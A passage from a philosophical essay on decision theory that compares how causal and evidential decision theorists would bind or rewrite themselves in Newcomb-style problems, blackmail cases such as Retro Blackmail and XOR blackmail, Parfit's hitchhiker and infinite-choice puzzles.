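Soares and Fallenstein point out that q can consistently be 1 under some ways of constructing the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the patch. It would pay because its total loss would be $149 million, $1 million less than it expects to lose with the patch. A functional decision theorist, who treats her own choice and the predicted one as a single choice, would install the patch and lose nothing.

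The value q = 1 is consistent because an agent that is sure its predicted counterpart will decline the patch has a reason to decline, and if the prediction is perfect, the counterpart declines as well. At q = 0 the agent is indifferent, so CDT permits it to install the patch. If q is even slightly above 0, CDT no longer permits this. At q = 0.001, for example, avoiding the patch is worth $50,000.

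Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent. Its original code existed from its first moment, so even a rule it installed then would treat the researcher's prediction as fixed. A plain CDT agent gives in to the demand, and so does every successor it would choose to build. Only the programmers could have prevented this, because their choices determined the code the researcher stole. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave an AI system to repair its own decision theory, since a system that starts with CDT will keep treating such predictions as fixed.

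A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic and deny that the agent made a mistake. On her view, the agent was unlucky to start with code that invites blackmail, and it then made the best choice available at every step. Two-boxers usually defend themselves the same way, by saying that the predictor offers them worse options than it offers one-boxers. The defence is harder to accept here, because the agent spends $49 million to stay vulnerable to a threat that exists only because the agent is vulnerable.

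### Predictions made before birth

People have no source code to steal, but they can be in a similar position. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even a causal decision theorist who could bind herself to any plan from the first moment of her life would be too late to influence the forecast, so she would take both boxes and get $1,000. Meacham uses the case against philosophers who blame such losses on an inability to bind oneself, since this agent can bind herself and it doesn't help.

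The case also limits Burgess's advice to commit ourselves now, while we are still in the first stage. If a predictor relies on facts about us at birth, we are already past that stage.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, imagine a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA. Under CDT, she has no reason to commit to one-boxing at any time after her birth, but if she could somehow intervene on her genes before birth, she should give herself those of a one-boxer. Which policy is best *ex ante* under CDT therefore depends on how early she evaluates them. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using an evidential standard, under which a policy is ex ante optimal if the agent's expected payoff, given that she has that policy, is as high as it can be.

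Even if forecasts from DNA were right only 51% of the time, one-boxers would average $19,000 more than two-boxers, and son-of-CDT would still recommend taking both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that moderately accurate predictors are feasible with present technology and could use statistical patterns in things like people's ages, school grades and places of birth. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes from such a predictor.

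### Whether the answer depends on the causal graph

The case for son-of-CDT relies on a claim about what the rewriting causes, so it needs a causal model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often treat causal diagrams as aids to intuition, without giving them a clear formal status. He proposes structural equations instead, which compute each variable from its causes. To model an intervention, one replaces a single variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes the other variables.

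His method makes the difference between the two scanners easy to see. For the morning scanner, the equations are:

- Forecast := f(original code)
- Rule after noon := g(original code)
- Choice := h(rule after noon)

For the afternoon scanner, the forecast has a different equation:

- Forecast := f(rule after noon)

When the agent considers installing a rule, she replaces the equation for "rule after noon" with the new rule. This changes the afternoon scanner's forecast but not the morning scanner's. Any model whose equations represent physical influence will give this result.

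The result changes if she imagines intervening on her decision function, as FDT recommends. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws the prisoner's dilemma between twins both as a causal decision theorist would see it and as a functional decision theorist would. If we draw the scanners the functional way, the morning scanner's forecast changes with the agent's choice, and she never has a reason to take both boxes. But drawing the graph that way already assumes that FDT is right about subjunctive dependence, so the graph can't show which theory is right.

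Some philosophers have tried to reach one-boxing without leaving causal decision theory. Neal discusses Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because deliberating only reveals a view she already had. Her decision would then come early enough to cause the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. If Spohn were right, a causal agent would have much less need to rewrite herself.

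CDT also models the rewriting oddly. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, an agent evaluating an intervention has to make it as an outsider to the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen it. But in Retro Blackmail the researcher has foreseen the patch, or at least whether the agent would choose it. The agent therefore evaluates the patch as if it would surprise the researcher, though she knows it can't. The cost she calculates belongs to a situation that a perfect predictor rules out, like one copy cooperating while the other defects.

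Soares and Fallenstein raise a more basic worry. CDT requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, but an accurate physical description of the agent would contain only transistors or neurons, and somebody has to decide which of them make up the action. This hardly matters for a person signing a contract, but if an agent runs on several machines and changes them one after another, it may be unclear when the rewriting happens, and so which forecasts come after it. Two causal decision theorists who defined the action differently could then install different rules.

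### The agent who may be a simulation

The argument so far assumes that the agent knows she is the one who will collect the money. But a predictor might forecast her choice by running a detailed simulation of her, and to predict her choice well, the simulation would have to find itself facing the same two boxes. In that case, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues list several writers who have used this uncertainty to defend one-boxing, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

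If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. When she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She reaches this answer by ordinary causal reasoning, and she doesn't need to think the possibilities equally likely. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

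The same reasoning would protect an agent from Retro Blackmail. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the researcher's simulation, and expects its counterpart to decline the patch. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs $50 million. Accepting therefore gains $25 million on average, so declining is no longer a stable choice. An agent with these beliefs would not pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

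This defence works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. A simulation that wanted money for itself and expected the predictor to switch it off would have no causal reason to take one box. For the same reason, the defence does not help the selfish copies in the prisoner's dilemma, who gain by defecting even if neither knows which copy it is.

The defence also seems to require a predictor who simulates the agent. *notes on can you control the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm. A predictor can reason accurately about what the algorithm will return without simulating the whole person. An agent who feels the wind on her face might then be sure that she is not the predictor's model. If the predictor bases the forecast on her DNA, there may be no simulation that she could mistake herself for.

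Cooper and colleagues try to extend the defence to such cases. They suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If a forecast is sure to match an agent's choice, she might treat it as she would an exact copy of herself. They also ask whether some reasonable set of beliefs about who and where she is would always allow CDT to recommend the ex ante optimal policy.

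They model a predictor with 75% accuracy using a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random, and if tails, the predictor simulates the agent and copies her choice. On average this setup contains one and a half agents, because the real one always exists and the simulation exists half the time. Under *generalised thirding*, the agent divides her credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position. She therefore thinks it one-third likely that she is a simulation, and one-boxing is better by about $332,667. Multiplied by the one and a half expected agents, that is $499,000, the difference between a committed one-boxer's expected $750,000 and a two-boxer's $251,000. The causal and ex ante calculations agree because the causal agent counts each place where her choice has an effect.

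The general theorems concern an agent who may randomise, so her policy assigns a probability to each act. A *dependence function* describes how the behaviour of predictors, twins and the like varies with her policy. Cooper and colleagues extend generalised thirding by giving more weight to things whose behaviour responds more strongly to changes in her policy. They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, CDT with these beliefs permits a policy if and only if no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the ex ante expected payoff. CDT therefore always permits an ex ante optimal policy, since no shift can improve on it.

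Two of the assumptions are particularly important. The first is that the version of CDT is "ratificationist", meaning that an agent may follow a policy if it is causally best on the supposition that she is following it. The second is that, given their policies, the agent and the things that depend on her randomise independently each time they act. Cooper and colleagues show that they can't drop this second assumption.

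To permit the best policy is also less than to require it. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora must choose twice, with a drug that stops her from remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Her behaviour depends on Dorothea's policy in a way that Dorothea can model as a vote among three simulations of herself. Three policies turn out to be compatible with CDT:

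| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her ex ante expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy available to her, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. A causal agent who expected to follow the worst policy would see no reason to change it. This can't happen in the ordinary Newcomb problem with a 50% chance of being the simulation, because one-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever she expects to do. But in more complicated problems, she might gain by binding herself to the best policy that CDT permits.

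The paper ends with an impossibility result. A dependence function can jump, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for people who were certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that when jumps are possible, there is a problem in which CDT, under every acceptable theory of who and where the agent is, rejects the only ex ante optimal policy. An acceptable theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treat the agent's act as making the same act by that copy more likely, and give no credence to situations that cannot arise.

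Neal also relies on simulations but draws a narrower conclusion. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If anything with the right organisation has a mind, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be indistinguishable from a real person's. The person could not tell whether she was the simulation, so CDT would recommend taking one box. If the simulations were somewhat unreliable and the predictor ran several, she might do best to choose at random. If the predictor uses statistics instead of simulation, Neal sees no reason for her to doubt who she is, and he recommends taking both boxes.

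The two approaches differ on the DNA predictor. On Neal's reasoning, a causal agent takes both boxes and most likely gets a smaller prize. Cooper and colleagues can make one-boxing compatible with CDT if the dependence is smooth, but only if the agent gives substantial credence to being, in some sense, the forecast derived from her genes. Their theorems show what follows from such beliefs, but they don't show that she should hold them. A causal decision theorist who is sure she is a person standing in front of two boxes has little reason to do so.

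## Why evidential decision theorists bind themselves before they learn more

An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is evidence that it is full. She needs no contract, new decision rule or doubt about whether she is a simulation to do this. She expects $990,000 whether or not somebody bound her the day before, so the binding would be worth nothing to her.

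All this assumes that she learns nothing important before she chooses. Suppose an assistant shows her the predictor's written forecast. She now knows whether the opaque box is full, so her choice is no longer evidence about its contents. Statisticians would say that the forecast *screens off* her choice from the contents. The transparent box still holds $1,000, so she takes both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* traces this on a graph. In the ordinary problem, the agent's choice is evidence about her decision rule, which is evidence about the forecast, which determines what is in the box. Observing the forecast blocks that route and leaves only the direct effect of her choice on her winnings.

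A hint is much less disruptive. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and a friend looks into the opaque box and reports whether it is full. Her reports are right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. If she reports a full box, the agent's probability that it is full is 99.99% if the agent takes one box and 50% if the agent takes both. One-boxing is then worth about $999,898 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent still takes one box. By the same calculation, the agent would take both only if the friend were wrong less than about once in 99,000 reports. With a predictor this accurate, the agent needs to guard only against information that is almost conclusive.

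### Boxes with nothing hidden

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent always gets conclusive information, because she can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the larger box if and only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The prediction has to be conditional on what she sees. If the predictor simply forecast what she would end up doing, she could make every forecast wrong by taking only the larger box when the million was missing and both boxes when it was there.

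An evidential decision theorist who sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. A 99% accurate predictor will usually have foreseen this, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If she had instead bound herself to leave the $1,000 whenever she saw the million, but stayed free to take it if the million was missing, she could expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, which is $979,010 more.

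A causal decision theorist does just as badly without the binding and would pay just as much for it if the offer comes before the forecast. Suppose instead that the offer comes after the predictor has filled the boxes, but while a cloth still covers them. If the predictor took such offers into account, an evidential decision theorist's acceptance is evidence that the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000, so the binding is worth as much to her as before. A causal decision theorist thinks that nothing she does can now change the contents. She puts the chance of a full box at 1%, and the binding would cost her $1,000 if the box is full, so she would pay up to $10 to avoid it.

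| When the offer of binding comes | Worth to a causal decision theorist | Worth to an evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| After the forecast, before she looks | −$10 | $979,010 |
| After she has seen the million | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) often point out that its followers leave Newcomb's problem rich. They can't say this of the transparent version, which the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* lists among the cases where followers of EDT do statistically worse than followers of some other rules.

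### A promise in the desert

Many people who would take both transparent boxes would keep a promise when the payoffs are the same. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

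Once she reaches the city, an evidential decision theorist sees no reason to pay, because she already knows she has survived and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. A causal decision theorist doesn't pay either, because paying can't affect a ride that has already happened. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

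An agent who will not pay gets a ride only if the driver misses the lie, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who has bound herself to pay loses $1,000 if the driver believes her and $1,000,000 if the driver wrongly takes her for a liar, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Binding is therefore worth $979,010, the same as in the transparent Newcomb problem.

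Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. The driver rescues the agent only if he expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards, and the predictor provides the million on the same condition. For a large prize M, a small sum K and predictive accuracy r, binding is worth (2r − 1)M − rK in both problems. In the ordinary Newcomb problem it is worth (2r − 1)M − K, because an agent bound to take only the opaque box gives up the small sum even when that box is empty.

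Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people would pay the driver but take both boxes because different details stand out in the two stories, and cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be more than a matter of presentation. If breaking her promise would trouble the agent more than losing $1,000, paying is her best option once she is in the city, and both theories tell her to pay without any binding. People who say they would pay may be imagining themselves with that conscience. The problem that decision theorists intend involves an agent who cares only about her life and her money.

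### Announcements that create a correlation

In the transparent-box and desert cases, the agent learns something that removes a correlation she would have liked to act on. Learning can also create a correlation she would do better to ignore. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes Desire Reflection, the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and argues that standard EDT violates it.

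One of his cases, as Meacham describes it, is a ten-game baseball series in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each game. The agent can bet on either team at these stakes:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she is told she will win, an evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1. If she is told she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 rather than $2. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. If she had bound herself beforehand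 to bet on the Yankees every time, she could have expected to gain $7, which is $14 better.

Before the announcement, her choice of bet is no evidence about who will win the game. Once she knows whether she will win her bet, she can infer the game's result from the team she bets on. Similarly, two dice are independent, but someone who knows that they add up to seven can work out one from the other. The evidential decision theorist treats this new connection as if betting on the Red Sox were a way to make them win.

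According to Meacham, a causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and finishes $7 ahead without binding herself. This is true of some versions of CDT, such as David Lewis's, in which the agent weighs outcomes by their objective chances given her act. The Yankees' chance of winning stays at 90% whatever the predictor announces. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that this approach leads to terrible choices in other cases. The agent would pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, even after a reliable oracle tells her it will land tails. Gallow's causal decision theorist instead holds fixed every fact that her act doesn't influence, including how the coin will land.

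Gallow's approach makes the causal decision theorist's choice between the baseball bets less straightforward. Suppose she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, and the predictor announces that she will lose. She should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which is a reason to bet on them. But as she comes to expect to bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. With these payoffs, she prefers the Red Sox when her probability of betting on the Yankees is above one third, and the Yankees when it is below. She too might want to settle her bets before the predictor speaks.

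CDT gives a clearer answer in XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true.) The agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The letter explains all this. For simplicity, the predictor never makes a mistake.

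An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would make her certain that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, while refusing would make her certain that she has termites and has lost $1,000,000. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. Let p be the probability that she does. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, which has probability 1 − p, and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, and never pays. If she binds herself to refuse before any letter comes, she therefore saves (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, or $900 if p is 10%. A causal decision theorist refuses without being bound, since she knows that paying won't affect the state of her house.

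In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI system that invests in the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher who writes to it demands $100 million. If the system follows EDT, binding itself to refuse is worth 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million, although the expected cost of the scandal is only $600,000.

The tickle defence, which lets an evidential decision theorist smoke in the smoking lesion problem, does not help in these blackmail cases, because the correlation comes from the predictor's policy for sending letters and remains even if she knows exactly what she is inclined to do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain that she won't. Paying then has probability zero, so EDT can't evaluate it. They agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory can't be the correct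 theory of rational choice if it gives good results only when somebody else has already picked the right act for the agent.

### Paying to stay ignorant

If information would lead an agent to choose badly, she can bind herself before it arrives or avoid receiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. If the blindfold restores the ordinary Newcomb problem, she will take one box and expect $990,000, so the blindfold is worth $979,000. Binding is worth $10 more because it lets her take the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the million is missing.

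The blindfold works only if the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it. In the problem as stated, the predictor forecasts what she would do on *seeing* two full boxes. Wearing the blindfold doesn't change the fact that she would take both if she saw them, so the million would probably be missing and she would have paid for nothing. The other two cases don't have this difficulty. In the baseball series, she should pay up to $1.40 a game to keep the predictor quiet, and before a blackmail letter arrives, she should pay up to (1 − p) × $1,000 to have it intercepted.

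Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. They argue that she can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so she will act differently only if she learns that another act is better. More formally, choosing the best act for each message she might receive is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing one act in advance for all of them.

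This reasoning works only if the probability of each message doesn't depend on what she will do. In the baseball case it does, because the predictor will announce a win 90% of the time if she bets on the Yankees and 10% of the time if she bets on the Red Sox. If she switches from the Yankees to the Red Sox, she hears mostly of losses and loses an average of $0.70 a game. Switching would earn her 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $1 = $1.70 a game if she still heard of a win 90% of the time. After each announcement, she chooses the best bet given what she has heard, but she doesn't take into account that betting this way makes bad announcements more common.

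Brian Skyrms described this feature of EDT in 1982. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming because they regard information as a tool. An agent who expects to hear lies can disregard them, but these agents expect learning the truth to leave them worse off. An evidential decision theorist might reply that her theory evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be, which depends on what she already knows. This explains why her preferences change, but not why she should trust the later preference, given that she could foresee it and would have paid to prevent it.

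The change looks irrational because the agent can foresee it. A walker who plans to listen to a weather forecast may change her mind about her umbrella, but she can't say in advance which way. The evidential decision theorist now prefers the Yankees, but she knows before the predictor speaks that she will prefer the Red Sox whatever she hears. Likewise, she prefers one box while the cloth is on but knows that she will prefer both when it comes off, whether or not the million is there.

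Arntzenius argues that standard CDT does not violate Desire Reflection, even though a causal decision theorist will bind herself on Monday to take one box on Wednesday. She binds herself because doing so affects Tuesday's forecast. Wednesday's act won't affect that forecast, so even on Monday she can think that taking both boxes would be the better act on Wednesday. Her opinion of the later act never changes, whereas the evidential decision theorist's does. For the same reason, a causal decision theorist has no use for the blindfold, since she takes both boxes with or without it.

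### The rule an evidential agent would install

Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT is unstable under self-modification "for similar reasons" to CDT. They don't derive what an evidential agent would choose if she could replace her whole decision rule, so the derivation that follows is a reconstruction modelled on their treatment of CDT.

Suppose the agent can install any rule at time t. Under EDT, she ranks the rules by her expected utility conditional on installing each one and on everything she knows at t. Installing a rule is evidence about any forecast that reflects how she would behave, even one made long ago, unless she already knows what the predictor did. She will therefore choose a rule that takes account of her correlations with past and future predictions, except where she already knows at t what the predictor did.

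The new rule must also specify how she responds to what she learns after t. She chose it by averaging over everything she might learn, so it prescribes whatever response belonged to the best overall policy as judged at t. She thus becomes updateless, meaning that she keeps judging policies by her beliefs at t even after she learns more. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* defines an updateless EDT that conditions on the agent's decision rule and on no observations, which is what she would install if she could do so before receiving any evidence.

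The case of the two scanners shows how this differs from son-of-CDT, the rule that a causal agent would install. The agent can rewrite herself at noon, after the morning scanner has examined her and before the afternoon scanner does. In this version, both games use transparent boxes, which she will first see tomorrow. An evidential agent installs a policy of leaving the $1,000 whenever she sees the million, in both games, and can expect 2 × $990,010 = $1,980,020. A causal agent installs that policy only for the afternoon scanner and can expect $990,010 + $11,000 = $1,001,010. If neither rewrites herself, each can expect $22,000.

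Suppose the evidential agent saw the morning scanner's boxes at eleven, and the million was there. At noon, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind in that game would only cost her $1,000, so she installs a rule of taking both boxes from the morning scanner. At 10:30, before she saw the boxes, she would have installed the opposite rule for the same game. The causal agent has to bind herself before the predictor finishes examining her, while the evidential agent has until she learns the result.

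An evidential agent can therefore escape Retro Blackmail, in which a researcher obtains an AI system's original source code before the system can patch itself. A causal agent might pay $49 million to avoid the patch. An evidential agent installs the patch because it treats its decision to do so as evidence that the researcher predicted this and will not release the virus. If the virus were already out, the evidential agent would pay the $100 million.

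Meacham finds a similar contrast when the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Binding then doesn't help the causal decision theorist, but it still helps the evidential decision theorist unless her initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes. In that case, she will take both boxes however early she can bind herself, and will probably be poor.

Meacham denies that this complaint about poverty is fair to EDT. He thinks it has force when an agent expects one choice to make her richer and then makes the other. This agent never expected one-boxing to make her rich, because she has always known that the box was empty. Someone might object that if the predictor works by a chance process with a 99.9% success rate, one-boxers do better on average by the objective chances. Meacham replies that if she doesn't know the chances, the objection unfairly relies on her ignorance,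 and if she does know them, her initial beliefs were already out of line with them. His reply seems right for an agent who has always known that the box was empty, but it doesn't help the agent who saw the boxes at eleven, because at ten she did expect to be richer if she left the $1,000 behind.

People acquire evidence all the time, so an evidential agent has a reason to modify herself as early as she can, even before she hears of any particular predictor. Her new rule will sometimes require her to accept losses that make sense only from her earlier standpoint. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor asks her for money because a coin has already landed the wrong way. The derivation also assumes a plain form of EDT. The tickle defence suggests that an agent might know her own inclinations so well that installing a rule gives her no evidence about past forecasts. She would then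 ignore those forecasts, as a causal agent does.

### Binding for the sake of good news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he meant choosing acts because they are signs of good things that the agent cannot affect. If the accusation is fair, an evidential decision theorist might bind herself merely because doing so is a sign of such things. Gallow gives an example with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which always have the same contents. Each holds $100 if an accurate predictor expected the agent to take Lefty and $10 if it expected her to take Righty. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty.

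Ordinarily she would do this without binding herself. But suppose somebody is going to open both boxes before she chooses. She will then see that they hold the same amount and have no reason to prefer either, so suppose she will toss a coin to decide, and that the predictor can foresee how it lands. She can expect $55. If she binds herself to Lefty before the boxes are opened, she can expect $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $45 to bind herself, even if the predictor has already filled the boxes.

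Gallow asks us to imagine watching a friend make this choice while we can see inside the boxes. We see the friend pay for one of two identical prizes, whatever the boxes contain. Gallow thinks an agent who insists on Lefty controls what it is reasonable for her to believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money. Functional decision theorists would also choose Lefty, but they would reject this diagnosis because they think the forecast depends on her decision function. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) make the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because other theories, including FDT, give the same verdict there.

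The smoking lesion problem is a better test because it has no predictor. Suppose people who pledge never to smoke are slightly less likely to have the lesion. An evidential decision theorist who expects to notice an urge later, and to smoke once she has taken it into account, could have a reason to take the pledge now. With the payoffs given earlier, the pledge is worth taking if it lowers her probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point. She would be binding herself purely to get better news about whether she has the lesion, since the pledge does nothing to prevent cancer and means giving up a pleasure worth $1,000.

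She can avoid this result if she knows why she is tempted to take the pledge and if, given those motives, taking it is no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the lesion problem is unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers use cases like XOR blackmail instead.

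In XOR blackmail, however, early binding *prevents* an evidential decision theorist from managing the news. Before the letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so she sees it as a waste of money. Gallow's sticker example is similar. Santa has left a toy in one of two gifts and coal in the other, and one gift is for the agent and the other for her sister. An oracle reveals that the agent will put a decorative sticker on the gift that contains the toy. If the toy is worth $100 to her, she would now pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Before the oracle spoke, putting the sticker there was no evidence about where the toy was, so she would have been glad to bind herself not to pay.

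Early binding can protect an evidential decision theorist from a misleading correlation if she comes to believe in it through a later message. If she believes in it from the outset, she will also rely on it when she decides how to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must take $1 or $100 and is almost certain that she will take the $1. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. She regards taking the $100 as evidence of a cosmic ray, and therefore of a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. A contract to take the $100 would help her only if she could sign it without regarding her signature as evidence of a cosmic ray.

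## Foreseeable losses for agents who cannot bind themselves

In the cases so far, agents have wanted to bind themselves because a predictor was about to study them or because they were about to learn something. Binding can be just as valuable when neither is true. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) describes an agent who meets no predictor and wants the same things throughout, but whose choices together ruin her even though each one looks right.

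### An apple in infinitely many pieces

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. He offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece within two minutes. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10.

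Suppose Eve is sure that what she does with one piece won't affect what she does with the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing the first piece won't prevent the loss of 10. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking one more is safe. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2 in either case, so she should take it. Since the same reasoning applies to every later piece, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0. An evidential decision theorist does the same, provided she doesn't regard taking one piece as evidence about what she will do with the rest.

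If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only the first n pieces, she would get 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.75 for two pieces and more than 0.999 for ten. No n is best, because one more piece is always slightly better, but every such plan beats taking the whole apple by more than nine points. The plan's value approaches 1 as n grows, yet taking the whole apple is worth −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) calls this kind of problem "discontinuity at infinity".

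Eve could also avoid the loss if she chose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to choosing an outfit. If there are finitely many outfits, and one pair of trousers goes better than any other with every combination of shoes and shirt, the best outfit must include those trousers. If there are infinitely many outfits, there may be no best one, so this conclusion doesn't follow. Eve can therefore accept that each piece is worth taking, whatever she does with the others, and still choose some large finite number of them.

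When the offers come one by one, she never faces that choice. She might plan to stop after a million pieces, but she will then see that one more does no harm. Even a firm resolution may fail. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out that if she has a one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later piece, independently of the others, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

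### A traveller who keeps turning back

Nobody will ever face infinitely many offers, but at least causal decision theorists can suffer such losses without them. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who knows that Death will look for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he thinks Death is probably waiting there and Damascus would be safer, but as soon as he expects to go to Damascus, he thinks Aleppo would be safer.

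Whichever act the man settles on, settling on it gives him reason to prefer another, a problem philosophers call *decision instability*. Gibbard and Harper blame the strangeness on his situation rather than on causal decision theory. The instability does him little harm, since the two cities he is choosing between are equally dangerous.

In Reed Richter's 1986 version, repeatedly changing his mind does harm the man. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. If he is still outside then, Death's jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is tired and thirsty, and he chooses his direction one step at a time. According to Meacham, if he follows CDT, he will walk towards one city until he becomes more confident that Death is there, then turn round, and repeat this until he has just enough time to reach the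 nearer city. He wastes four hours in the desert, as he could have foreseen when he set out. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

If the man knows that he will turn back, a few steps towards Aleppo may give him no reason to be more confident of ending up there. Meacham therefore adds that after each step the man might involuntarily take further steps in random directions, so getting closer to Aleppo does make it more likely that he will end up there. An evidential decision theorist, by contrast, walks straight to one of the cities, because he regards them as equally dangerous and would rather face the danger with a drink.

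### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve, if she can't bind herself or influence her later choices, is rationally required to take every piece. They say that people like her are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues never state the principle in those words, but they confirmed to Meacham that it is their position.

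The principle needs an exception. Adam Elga, one of the three, pointed out that a rule could require people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. The rule would harm only people who can't bind themselves, yet that harm would plainly count against it. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, desires and available acts.

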